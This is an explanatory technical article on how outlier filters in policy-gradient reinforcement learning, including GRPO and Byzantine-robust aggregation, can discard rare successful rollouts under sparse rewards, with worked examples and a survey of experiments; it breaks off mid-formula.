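# How outlier filters discard rare successes in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

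## Policy gradients, sparse rewards and outlier filters

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. The program's rule for choosing its next step is called its policy, and one complete attempt, from the start to the final reward, is called a rollout (or trajectory). Developers use this method to train robots and game-playing programs, and to train large language models on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answer.

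A reward is sparse when it is zero on most rollouts and comes only with success, usually at the end. The success rate, p, is the probability that the current policy earns the reward on one rollout. On hard problems p is small, so a success is an outlier, a value far from the rest of the data. Many training systems contain outlier filters, rules that remove or shrink contributions because they differ from the rest. Engineers add these filters to keep training stable or to protect it from faulty and malicious participants, but the filters may also suppress the few rollouts that succeeded.

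### How a policy learns from rollouts

The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount on later ones. For a language model, this sum reduces to a single reward, even if the response is several thousand tokens long. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action and assign a reward of zero to every token but the last, which receives the reward R for the whole response.

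A policy has adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network are its weights. Write J(θ) for the expected return. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces response y to prompt x. The factor ∇ log π, called the score, points in the direction that makes this rollout more probable. There are far too many possible responses to compute the expectation exactly, so the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 estimates it by sampling rollouts, multiplying each one's score by its return, and averaging the results. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a success adds its whole score to the sum and a failure adds nothing.

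The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy in any one batch. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this high variance as a frequent weakness of REINFORCE that can slow learning. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) states that reducing the expected squared length of the gradient to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rollouts, so making ε ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many.

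The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value, the baseline b, from each return before multiplying by the score. This does not change the expected gradient, provided that b does not depend on the rollout in question, because the scores average to zero. Each rollout's probability times its score equals the gradient of that probability. The probabilities of all rollouts sum to 1, so their gradients sum to the gradient of 1, which is 0.

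A common choice for b is the policy's average return from the same starting point. Subtracting b from a rollout's return gives the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the baseline. For single actions, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, writes the advantage as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the expected return after action a in state s minus the expected return from s under the policy as a whole. A failed rollout now has a negative advantage, so it also contributes to the update, which makes it less probable.

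How much noise a baseline removes depends on the success rate. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, work out a two-action case in which using the exact average return as the baseline increases the variance once the success rate passes two thirds. A baseline does little when successes are rare. At a success rate of 1 in 100, their formulas give a variance reduction of only about 2 per cent.

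### Group-normalised advantages

Estimating the average return often takes an additional network about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the G rewards in the group and std for their standard deviation. Every token of response i then carries the same advantage Aᵢ. The group in *DeepSeekMath* had 64 responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied the method to a much-publicised reasoning model, used 16 responses per question and 32 questions per training step.

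*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines a binary reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. With eight correct responses, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a lone success. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and, as Pan and colleagues note, the group yields no learning signal.

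The division can bias the estimate, and some variants drop it. Han and Hu show that subtracting only the group mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response with the average of the others, and that this comparison gives an unbiased gradient.

The probability ratio between the new and old policies also matters for filters. The policy that generated a rollout is often slightly older than the policy in training. Algorithms correct for this difference with the ratio, which is the new policy's probability for an action or response divided by the old policy's. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO descends, and GRPO itself both clip this ratio in their objectives to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which discourages large changes in a single update.

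### Why training systems filter

A single extreme contribution can dominate the average used to update a policy. If it points the wrong way, the update damages the policy, which then generates the next batch of rollouts. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, point out that standard PPO code clips the probability ratio, the loss of the network that estimates returns, and the gradient. These clips resemble methods from robust statistics, which deals with outlier-rich data. Garg and colleagues replaced all three with one robust estimator, a geometric median of block averages, and their method nearly matched PPO on a set of simulated-robot tasks.

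Such filtering is routine in current work, even when attackers are not a concern. In their GRPO comparison runs, Pan and colleagues clip the probability ratio with ε = 0.2, cap the gradient norm at 1.0, and mask whole responses when the training and generation software assign them probabilities that differ too much.

Attackers become a concern when training runs on machines that its organisers do not control. *F-TIS* (2026) describes distributed rollout generation as an increasingly popular way to speed up GRPO. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from a pool that contributors could join without permission. The project built checks against contributors who might run a smaller model than the one requested, cut responses short to save computation, or pick easy problems.

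In federated reinforcement learning, participants keep their rollouts private and send gradients to a central server. Fan and colleagues have in mind hospitals that cannot share patient records. In each round the server sends out the current policy, each participant samples rollouts and returns a gradient, and the server combines the gradients. An attacker or a robot with a hardware fault may return nonsense.

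The literature covers both faulty and malicious participants with one worst-case notion, the Byzantine worker, which may send anything. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that Byzantine workers may collude and that an opponent who knows the algorithm and has read every message may choose what they send. A worker that sends nothing because its network failed also counts as Byzantine.

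The contamination fraction, α, is the share of contributions that may come from Byzantine workers, so at least (1 − α)K of the K workers are honest. With a trusted server, α must be below one half, because a Byzantine majority could outvote the honest workers. Without a trusted server, Jordan and colleagues require α to be below one quarter.

Robust aggregation combines contributions using a rule whose output a minority of bad ones cannot move far. Jordan and colleagues define "far" by requiring that the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the plain average of the honest contributions be at most a constant times α times the average squared distance between two honest contributions. The permitted error therefore grows with the disagreement among honest workers. Bad workers can do little harm when the honest ones nearly agree, but the guarantee allows a large error when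 the honest ones differ widely, for instance because one has had a success and the others have not.

### What filters do and what they act on

*RoPoLL* (2026) dates the best-known aggregation rules to 2017 (Krum) and 2018 (the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean). These rules and PPO's clipping methods fall into four types.

| Operation | Effect on an extreme value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
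| Trimming | It drops out before averaging | Trimmed mean |
| Clipping | It shrinks to a threshold and stays in the average | Ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO; a cap on gradient length |
| Taking a central value | Its side of the centre counts, its size hardly at all | Coordinate-wise median; geometric median |
| Rejection by distance or anomaly score | The whole contribution goes | Krum, which selects updates close to their neighbours |

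The same operation can act at several points of the calculation, and the point matters at least as much as the operation:

- A filter on the reward that discards unusually high returns removes a success before it has any advantage.
- A clip on the advantage keeps the rollout and cuts its weight.
- A clip on the probability ratio limits how far one batch of data can shift the policy.
- A cap on the length of an averaged gradient shrinks successes and failures alike, whereas a filter on separate gradients can single out the success.
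- Rejection of a whole worker, which is how the filter of Fan and colleagues operates, takes away everything that the worker sent in that round.

Some safety checks fall outside this classification, such as the requirement by Jaghouar and colleagues that reported rewards and advantages lie within predefined bounds. If a reward can only be 0 or 1, a genuine 1 passes this check however rare it is, because the check compares it with the possible values and not with the rest of the batch. A bound on advantages could still exclude a rare success if it were based on typical values. Under GRPO's formula, a lone success among G responses has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is about 7.9 in a group of 64.

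### A running example

The smallest useful model of a sparse reward has one parameter and one decision per rollout. It is the two-action case of Pan and colleagues with a low success rate. The policy succeeds (a = 1) with probability

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and fails (a = 0) otherwise. The reward equals a. Setting θ to about −4.6 gives p = 0.01, one success per hundred rollouts on average.

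The score follows from the derivative of the sigmoid, dp/dθ = p(1 − p). For a success, the derivative of log p is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p. For a failure, the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = −p. Both cases fit the formula a − p. With p itself as the baseline, which is the exact average return, the advantage is also a − p. A rollout's contribution to the gradient estimate is advantage times score, or (a − p)²:

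- a success contributes (1 − p)² = 0.99² = 0.9801
- a failure contributes p² = 0.01² = 0.0001

Both numbers are positive, so either outcome raises θ and makes success more probable, though a failure raises it only slightly. The expected reward is p, so the true gradient is the derivative of p with respect to θ, which is p(1 − p) = 0.0099. The average contribution, 0.01 × 0.9801 + 0.99 × 0.0001, is also 0.0099.

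The example is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand what a given filter does to a success. It leaves out that a real policy has billions of parameters, that its gradients are vectors that can point in conflicting directions, and that its baseline is an estimate.

### The argument in four premises

The case against outlier filters under sparse rewards runs as follows.

1. Honest policy gradients are heavy-tailed. Their extreme values fall off only as a power law, so contributions far from the rest occur regularly without any fault or attack.
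2. When the reward is sparse, the few successful rollouts carry most of the signal from which the policy learns.
3. Outlier filters remove or shrink the contributions of those rollouts.
4. A filter that compares contributions with one another cannot tell a rare success from a faulty or forged one.

Outlier filters protect against bad contributions but reduce sample efficiency. The more strongly a filter suppresses outliers, the more rollouts the learner needs to reach a given performance.

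Premises 2 and 3 are enough to imply a loss. Premise 4 makes that loss a trade-off, because without it a better filter could let the successes through and stop the rest. In the running example, a Byzantine worker that sends 0.9801 has sent exactly what an honest success would produce. Work on related problems reports the same difficulty. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) argues that robust aggregation assumes that honest gradients are similar, and that it fails when an attacker and a community with unusual but sincere preferences produce the same update. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), on language models that pass internal states to one another, observes that an honest participant can be an outlier because it alone saw some piece of information. Neither paper concerns sparse rewards, so they make premise 4 plausible but don't establish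 it.

Premise 1 is less essential than its position in the list suggests. In the running example, no contribution can exceed 1, which rules out a power-law tail, yet the success contributes 9,801 times as much as a failure.

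## Heavy tails in honest policy gradients

A quantity is heavy-tailed when extreme values occur far more often than they would under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Researchers use the term for several properties, and policy gradients have only some of them. The distinction matters because a filter that handles one kind of extreme value well can do harm when applied to another.

### Tail index, kurtosis and skewness

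The strict definition concerns how fast large values become rare. In the form that Garg and colleagues adopt for their study of PPO, a non-negative quantity w is heavy-tailed if, for large t,

P(w ≥ t) ≈ c · t^(−ν)

where c and ν are positive constants. The exponent ν is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. If ν is 2, doubling the threshold t divides the probability of exceeding it by only four. For a Gaussian, moving the threshold from two standard deviations to four divides that probability by about 700. The tail index also determines which averages are finite. The mean of w^k exists only if k is smaller than ν, so a quantity with a tail index of 2 or less has infinite variance.

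Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the distance from the average, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian. The fourth power gives a large weight to values far from the average, so a power-law tail makes kurtosis high, or infinite if ν is 4 or less. But a distribution can have high kurtosis without a power-law tail. The exponential distribution has a kurtosis of 9, yet its tail falls off faster than any power of t. Garg and colleagues list the exponential as fat-tailed, although it does not meet their definition.

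Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing preserves each deviation's sign, so skewness is positive when the extreme values lie above the mean and negative when they lie below it.

A value can also be rare and bounded, as success is in the running example. A contribution there takes one of two values, and the gap between them cancels out of the formula for kurtosis. With p = 0.01, this leaves

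kurtosis = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3 ≈ 101 − 3 = 98

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the kurtosis would be 998. However, the example is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because the contributions are bounded and every moment is therefore finite.

| Distribution | Power-law tail | Bounded | Kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | no | no | 3 | 0 |
| Exponential | no | no | 9 | 2 |
| Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom (bell-shaped, with power-law tails) | yes, ν = 4 | no | infinite | 0 |
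| Advantages in the running example, p = 0.01 | no | yes | 98 | +9.8 |
| Advantages in the running example, p = 0.99 | no | yes | 98 | −9.8 |

The last two rows have the same kurtosis, although the outlier is a single success in one and a single failure in the other. Readers of a study that reports only kurtosis therefore cannot tell whether a filter would remove good or bad rollouts.

Whether the tail is a power law affects how quickly averaging reduces error. In the running example, a batch of 10,000 rollouts contains about 100 successes, and its average is typically within about 10 per cent of the true gradient. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the error. If the tail is a power law with an index below 2, the error shrinks more slowly, because one enormous value can still shift the average of a large batch.

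### Measuring the gradients of PPO

Garg and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot control, with 30 random seeds per task. In each iteration, PPO collected 2,048 time steps and took 320 gradient steps on them in batches of 64. The first gradient step is on-policy because the policy is still the one that gathered the data, so every probability ratio is 1. The policy then changes, which makes the other 319 steps off-policy.

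To study the on-policy steps, they froze the networks, computed a separate gradient for each of the 64 samples in a batch, and took the kurtosis of the 64 gradient lengths. Their plots show its fourth root, which is about 1.31 for a Gaussian. They chose kurtosis because the established alternatives had worse faults. One estimator of the tail index returned 1.1 for a certain kind of Gaussian data when the correct value was 2. Another method tests whether the data are Gaussian but doesn't measure how heavy the tails are.

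The kurtosis of 64 numbers cannot exceed about 62, a maximum reached when 63 of them are equal and one differs. A batch of 64 rollouts from the running example with exactly one success would reach this maximum even though its values don't follow a power law. Kurtosis is therefore better suited to comparing stages of training, which is how Garg and colleagues mainly use it, than to proving that a tail follows a power law.

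As training went on, the on-policy kurtosis rose in the gradients of the policy network and, slightly less, in those of the critic, the network that predicts returns. An on-policy contribution to the policy gradient is a score multiplied by an advantage, so either factor could have been responsible. Garg and colleagues traced the outliers to the advantages, because dividing each gradient by its advantage left values that were light-tailed throughout training, while the kurtosis of the advantages kept rising.

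### Probability ratios as a second source

During off-policy steps, each contribution is also multiplied by the probability ratio. Garg and colleagues ran PPO without clipping, held a batch of data fixed, and recorded the gradients over all 320 steps. They did this at the start of training, at half of the maximum reward, and at the maximum. The kurtosis of the policy network's gradients rose as the steps accumulated, most steeply early in training, and dividing by the ratio removed the rise.

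A simple case, which they take from earlier work, shows how a ratio can acquire a true power-law tail. Suppose that a robot's action is a number x, which the old policy draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the new policy from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation S. The ratio of the two probability densities is

ρ(x) = (s/S) · exp[ (x²/2) · (1/s² − 1/S²) ]

If the new policy is no wider than the old one, the exponent is never positive and ρ is bounded. If it is wider, ρ grows exponentially with x², while the probability of drawing such an x falls exponentially with x². Together the two rates give a power law with tail index

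ν = S² / (S² − s²)

A new policy that is 10 per cent wider gives a tail index of 5.8. At 20 per cent the index is 3.3, so the kurtosis is infinite, and at 42 per cent it drops below 2, so the variance is infinite too. This power law follows from the mathematics, not from an estimate on 64 samples, but it depends only on how far the policy has moved since it gathered the data, not on the reward.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether this tail harms training. They ran unclipped PPO for 20 or 30 passes over each batch instead of the usual 10. The kurtosis of the ratios rose, performance fell, and training became unstable. The kurtosis of the advantages did not change, and successive policies stayed close to each other on average, so oversized updates are a less likely explanation for the drop in performance. Adding PPO's clips back into the calculation offset most of the extra kurtosis.

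### The outliers were bad actions

An outlier's sign matters more than its size for the argument about rare successes. When Garg and colleagues separated the advantages by sign, they found the growing tail among the negative ones. Positive advantages stayed light-tailed throughout training. In HalfCheetah, one of the eight tasks, histograms of the logarithms of the positive advantages hardly changed and resembled a Gaussian. The extreme values therefore came from actions that turned out much worse than the critic had predicted.

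The returns became only slightly more heavy-tailed before levelling off, and the critic's predictions showed no clear trend. Garg and colleagues therefore suggest that the critic overestimated the returns from the actions that received negative advantages. If so, the outliers are partly prediction errors, and an engineer would have good reason to suppress them.

Garg and colleagues clipped large negative advantages, tuning the threshold for each task. Performance improved on five of the eight tasks and did not change on the other three. Tuning for the best performance favours the clipped version, and they concede that such tuning may not be practical. The result still indicates that some negative outliers were harmful. The experiment did not clip positive advantages, so it provides no evidence on what clipping successes would do.

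The other remedy, the geometric median of block averages, can suppress outliers of either sign. With eight blocks per batch, it beat unclipped PPO and came close to standard PPO on seven tasks, all but Hopper. In these experiments, a strong outlier filter did not appear to remove anything the learner needed.

Heavy tails are also the main theoretical argument for such filters. Garg and colleagues quote a theorem that compares the errors that the median of means and the plain average may make with probability δ. The first error grows with √log(1/δ), and the second can grow with √(1/δ). At δ = 0.01 these factors are about 2 and 10. Premise 1 is therefore an argument both for and against filtering. If honest gradients are heavy-tailed, a filter will discard honest contributions, but the unfiltered average will also be less reliable.

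The MuJoCo results do not apply directly to sparse rewards, because the standard MuJoCo tasks give a reward at every time step, such as for forward speed. A competent policy collects this reward steadily, and the robot's mechanics limit how much better than usual a single step can be. But in Hopper, a fall ends the attempt and loses all the reward from the remaining steps. Good outcomes are therefore common and moderate in size, while the worst outcomes are rare and involve large losses.

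At a low success rate, by contrast, only a success can be an outlier. With p = 0.01 in the running example, a failure has an advantage of −0.01 and a success has an advantage of +0.99. If training raises p to 0.99, only a failure can be an outlier. The location of the tail therefore depends on the success rate as well as on the task.

### Whether gradient noise aids exploration

Some irregularity in the gradient may help a learner keep exploring. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, compared baselines that give gradient estimates with the same mean and variance, such as b* + ε and b* − ε, where b* is the baseline with the lowest variance. Their main example is a three-armed bandit, in which the learner makes one choice among three actions, here worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy chose the best action only about 0.6 per cent of the time. With ε = 1/2, some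 runs with the lower baseline quickly settled on the second-best action and stayed there, while all 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best one.

Chung and colleagues explain this by the direction of the updates. When the baseline is low, most returns exceed it, so almost any action the policy samples becomes more probable, whether it was good or not. They call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most sampled actions become less probable, so the policy keeps trying others.

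These experiments used the natural policy gradient, which here divides the update for an action by the action's probability, so rare actions produce very large updates. With a fixed baseline of −1 on the running example's two-armed bandit, which has rewards of 1 and 0, the share of runs that ended on the wrong action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent as the step size increased. The ordinary policy gradient is less fragile. Chung and colleagues prove that it eventually converges to the better action on the two-armed problem, though progress may be very slow. In a maze of four rooms, they found a clear difference between high and low baselines with the natural gradient but little difference with the ordinary one. In a follow-up test with the ordinary gradient, the higher baseline led to more exploration but lower returns.

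The two-armed case does not fit Garg and colleagues' reading of this work, which is that larger higher moments (averages of third and higher powers, on which skewness and kurtosis depend) improve exploration when the variance is fixed. Each contribution there has two possible values, and the kurtosis of a two-valued quantity depends only on p, so the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε give the same kurtosis and skewness of opposite sign. Yet Chung and colleagues prove that the policy may converge to the worse action if the baseline is more than 1 below b*, whereas with a baseline more than 1 above b*, the parameter θ will eventually pass any threshold in the direction of the better action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later also suggested that reducing committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance.

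In reply to the exploration argument, Garg and colleagues propose that deep reinforcement learning is so brittle that heavy tails cause more instability than useful exploration. As evidence, they found that clipping negative advantages helped and that extra passes over old data hurt. These findings are relevant to stability, but neither involved a rare success. Outliers can do damage on a task where they come from an overoptimistic critic and still be indispensable on a task where they come from a first success.

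Exploration can also come from heavy tails in the policy. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies* (2022) replaces the Gaussian from which a robot's actions are usually drawn with a heavy-tailed distribution. The heavy tails are in the actions rather than the gradient, but they affect the gradient too. Replacing the Gaussian directly made training unstable because gradient estimates varied strongly between samples, so the method averages over past gradients.

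### Measurements in language-model training

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses. When it is trained on a 0-or-1 reward, its gradient contributions for fixed parameters and a fixed set of prompts therefore have a largest value, and all their moments exist. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the GRPO gradient at the model's output layer as a weight times the difference between two vectors, one marking the sampled token and the other listing the token probabilities. That difference is never longer than √2, so any larger gradient at this layer must come from the weight, which depends on the advantage and the probability ratio.

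Premise 1 in its strict form is therefore false for this kind of training. Measurements are still useful, because a bounded quantity can resemble a power law over the range that a training run samples. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed gradient noise in pretraining a small model on web text, and *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports it in fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on question answering. Noise from sampling batches of text has nothing equivalent to the sign of an advantage, so these results do not show whether successes would be the outliers in reinforcement learning.

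*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest counterpart to the MuJoCo comparison by sign. Zhou, Lu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. They plotted the advantages and gradients of correct and incorrect responses separately in five bands of difficulty, before training and after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, most responses had advantages at or slightly above zero, while incorrect responses became rarer and their advantages became large and negative.

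GRPO's formula predicts this pattern. If a fraction q of the responses in a group is correct, the advantages are

√((1 − q)/q) for a correct response and −√(q/(1 − q)) for an incorrect one.

When one response in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong response has −0.26. When fifteen are correct, each has +0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87. This asymmetry remains without dividing by the standard deviation. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) omits that step, and in a group of k responses a lone correct one still has an advantage of (k − 1)/k, while each correct response has 1/k when only one is wrong. A training batch can therefore contain both hard problems, where the outliers are successes, and easy problems, where they are failures, and a kurtosis computed over the whole batch would mix the two.

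The division test used to find the source of the outliers in MuJoCo can also be applied to GRPO. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, without clipping and with ratios near 1, the length of a rollout's gradient is the size of its advantage times the length of its average score, which does not depend on how the advantage is calculated. Dividing the gradient's length by the size of the advantage would show whether some responses have extreme gradients for reasons unrelated to reward.

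Other studies record related quantities. *RLAR* (2026), which compares reward systems for language models, logs the smallest and largest advantage at each training step. Its better-performing method hit the limits on advantages more often than a single generic reward did, which suggests that large advantages do not always indicate a problem. But this is a correlation across a few runs with different rewards, and the better rewards may have improved performance for other reasons. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the variance of the gradient relative to its squared mean, a ratio that can be the same for a Gaussian and a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) separates the total weight on successes from the total weight on failures, but a few rollouts could account for most of either total.

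Old data also seems to produce outliers in language models, as it did in MuJoCo. In asynchronous training, where generation and updates run in parallel, *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tracked the effective sample size, which measures how many rollouts substantially influence the weighted average. In a run on school mathematics problems where the data lagged far behind the policy, this number collapsed until a few rollouts dominated each update, and performance then dropped sharply. Those rollouts dominated because of their probability ratios, so they were not necessarily successes. PPO's clipping rule only partly solves this problem because, as *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out, it sets no limit when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. With ε = 0.2 and a ratio of 10, an advantage of −1 enters the objective as −10, whereas an advantage of +1 enters as +1.2.

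Nobody appears to have computed kurtosis or a tail index separately for positive and negative advantages in language-model reinforcement learning, as has been done for MuJoCo. The expectation that successes form the upper tail on hard problems is based on GRPO's formula and low success rates. Zhou and colleagues' plots agree with the formula, but the extreme values they emphasise are failures on problems the model had mostly learned to solve.

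## How much learning comes from rare successes

According to premise 2, the few successful rollouts provide most of the learning signal when the reward is sparse. The running example lets us calculate their share exactly. The result may not extend to language models, because some experiments suggest that a policy can also learn a lot from its failures.

### The share of the gradient from successes

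In the running example, successes supply 99 per cent of the true gradient. They contribute 0.01 × 0.9801 and failures contribute 0.99 × 0.0001, for a total of 0.0099. For any success rate p, the share from successes is p(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p. Without a baseline, successes supply the whole gradient.

The same share applies to any policy with a 0-or-1 reward and a baseline of p, however many parameters the policy has. Scores average to zero over all rollouts, so

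p × (average score of successes) = −(1 − p) × (average score of failures)

The average failure score therefore points in the opposite direction to the average success score, and at p = 0.01 it is 1/99 as long. Failures carry information, because moving away from the average failure means moving towards the average success. But each failure carries little, since it takes about 99 of them to match one success at equal weight, and the baseline gives each failure a weight of only −0.01.

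The split also depends on the choice of baseline, so the figure of 99 per cent partly reflects that choice. With a constant baseline b, successes supply a fraction 1 − b of the expected gradient and failures supply b. If b is 1, a success has an advantage of 0 and a failure has an advantage of −1, so the whole gradient comes from failures, but its expected value is unchanged. A firmer basis for Premise 2 is how much a learner can find out from a limited number of failures.

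When there are only two actions, a failure reveals the right one, but most tasks have many ways to fail. Suppose a policy chooses among 100 equally likely answers, one of which is right, so p is still 0.01. Each answer has its own parameter, called a logit, and raising it makes the answer more likely. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, one success raises the right answer's logit by 0.99 and lowers every other logit by 0.01. With a baseline of 1, one failure lowers the sampled wrong answer's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the other 99 logits by 0.01.

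If the policy instead samples 100 answers and learns only from the failures, the right answer's logit rises by about 0.99, as much as it would from a single success. But about 36 of the 99 wrong answers were never sampled, and their logits rise by the same amount. The failures rule out some wrong answers but don't distinguish the right answer from the unsampled wrong ones. A language model can produce far more wrong responses than any batch can contain, so at a low success rate most of the probability taken from one wrong response goes to other wrong responses.

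*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which near misses gave a substantially stronger learning signal than random wrong answers.

### Groups with one success and groups with none

When one response out of G is correct, the mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so GRPO's formula gives the success an advantage of √(G − 1) and each failure −1/√(G − 1). In a group of 16, the success gets 3.87 and the 15 failures get −0.26 each, or −3.87 in total. Despite these equal weights, the success affects the policy much more, because the failures' average score vector is so short. In the running example, the success contributes 3.87 × 0.99 = 3.83 and the failures contribute 15 × 0.26 × 0.01 = 0.04, so successes again supply 99 per cent of the total. The successes' share is 1 − p for any group with mixed results, provided that the current policy generated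 the responses and no clip applies.

A group without a success produces no update. At a success rate of p = 0.01, all 16 responses in a group fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 per cent, so only about 15 per cent of groups contain a success. About 93 per cent of those groups contain exactly one. A filter that removes this single rollout before the advantages are computed leaves 15 identical rewards, so the group produces no update and learning can stall.

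| Success rate p | Share of the gradient from successes | Groups of 4 with mixed results | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 34% | 81% |

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 16 rollouts as the typical group size and notes that the mean of so few rewards is a poor estimate of the true success rate. At a success rate of p = 0.01, the mean of a group of 16 is either 0 or at least 0.0625, so it is never close to 0.01.

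Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, asked where to start a fixed budget of rollouts to get the least noisy gradient. Under the simplifying assumption that scores have the same typical length everywhere, each starting point should get rollouts in proportion to how often the policy reaches it times the standard deviation of the reward from there. For a 0-or-1 reward with success probability p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01.

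A policy that rarely solves a problem from the beginning may succeed much more often from halfway through a good solution. Wang and colleagues' method therefore saves partial rollouts and restarts from them. It saves only parts of successful rollouts, because continuations of long failed attempts tended to all fail. When the policy almost never succeeds, the method can begin with partial solutions from an expert. A rare success thus contributes more than its own gradient, because it also provides starting points from which some later rollouts succeed and others fail.

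### Unusual solutions to solvable problems

A success can be rare because the policy seldom solves the problem, as in the running example, or because it is an unusual solution to a problem that the policy often solves in other ways. Most experiments on language models concern unusual solutions, so they are indirect evidence about how filters behave when success rates are low.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train a language model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. They used 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts per theorem, and measured pass@N, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds. GRPO substantially improved pass@N for N from 1 to 16, but at large N the trained model did worse than the original model.

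To improve pass@N at large N, training has to make low-probability solutions more likely. Suppose training multiplies the probability of a correct answer by 1.2. If that probability was 1 in 512, pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 per cent. If it was 1 in 2, pass@512 barely changes because it was already almost 100 per cent.

He and colleagues then checked which solutions GRPO had reinforced. For each of the first 800 training problems, they ranked the 32 attempts by their probability under the starting model. At each rank, they computed the share of correct attempts whose probability was higher after training. They used this yes-or-no measure because the ratios of new to old probabilities contained extreme outliers. Correct attempts that were already likely usually gained probability, while the least likely ones almost never did. They call this pattern rank bias.

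GRPO's objective does not itself favour likely solutions, and He and colleagues suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Ratio clipping may contribute too. Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, multiplies the reward of a correct attempt by

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

where rank 1 is the most likely attempt in the group. With 32 attempts, the most likely one earns about 0.76 if it is correct and the least likely one earns 1. Wrong attempts still earn 0. As an alternative, He and colleagues made two optimisation passes over each batch instead of one.

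| Training method | Training problems solved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two passes | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with both | 8,065 |

The last three runs also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a separate run, that penalty alone stopped the decline at large N but did not substantially improve on the starting model. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered accuracy at pass@1 and pass@2. In a larger run, the combined method scored 48.8 per cent at pass@32 on the standard miniF2F benchmark, against 49.2 for an existing prover trained with GRPO. On He and colleagues' held-out theorems, it scored 88.8 per cent at pass@128, against 87.5 for the existing prover.

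The experiment shows that neglecting unusual solutions narrows what a model can find. However, the untrained model had already solved 80 per cent of the training problems within 32 attempts, so most of them were much easier than a problem with a success rate of 1 in 100.

### Group size and the loss of rare solutions

A second mechanism needs no bias in the optimiser. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without containing any example of a rare type of correct solution. If μ is the total success rate, τ the probability of the rare type, and N the group size, this happens with probability

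(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

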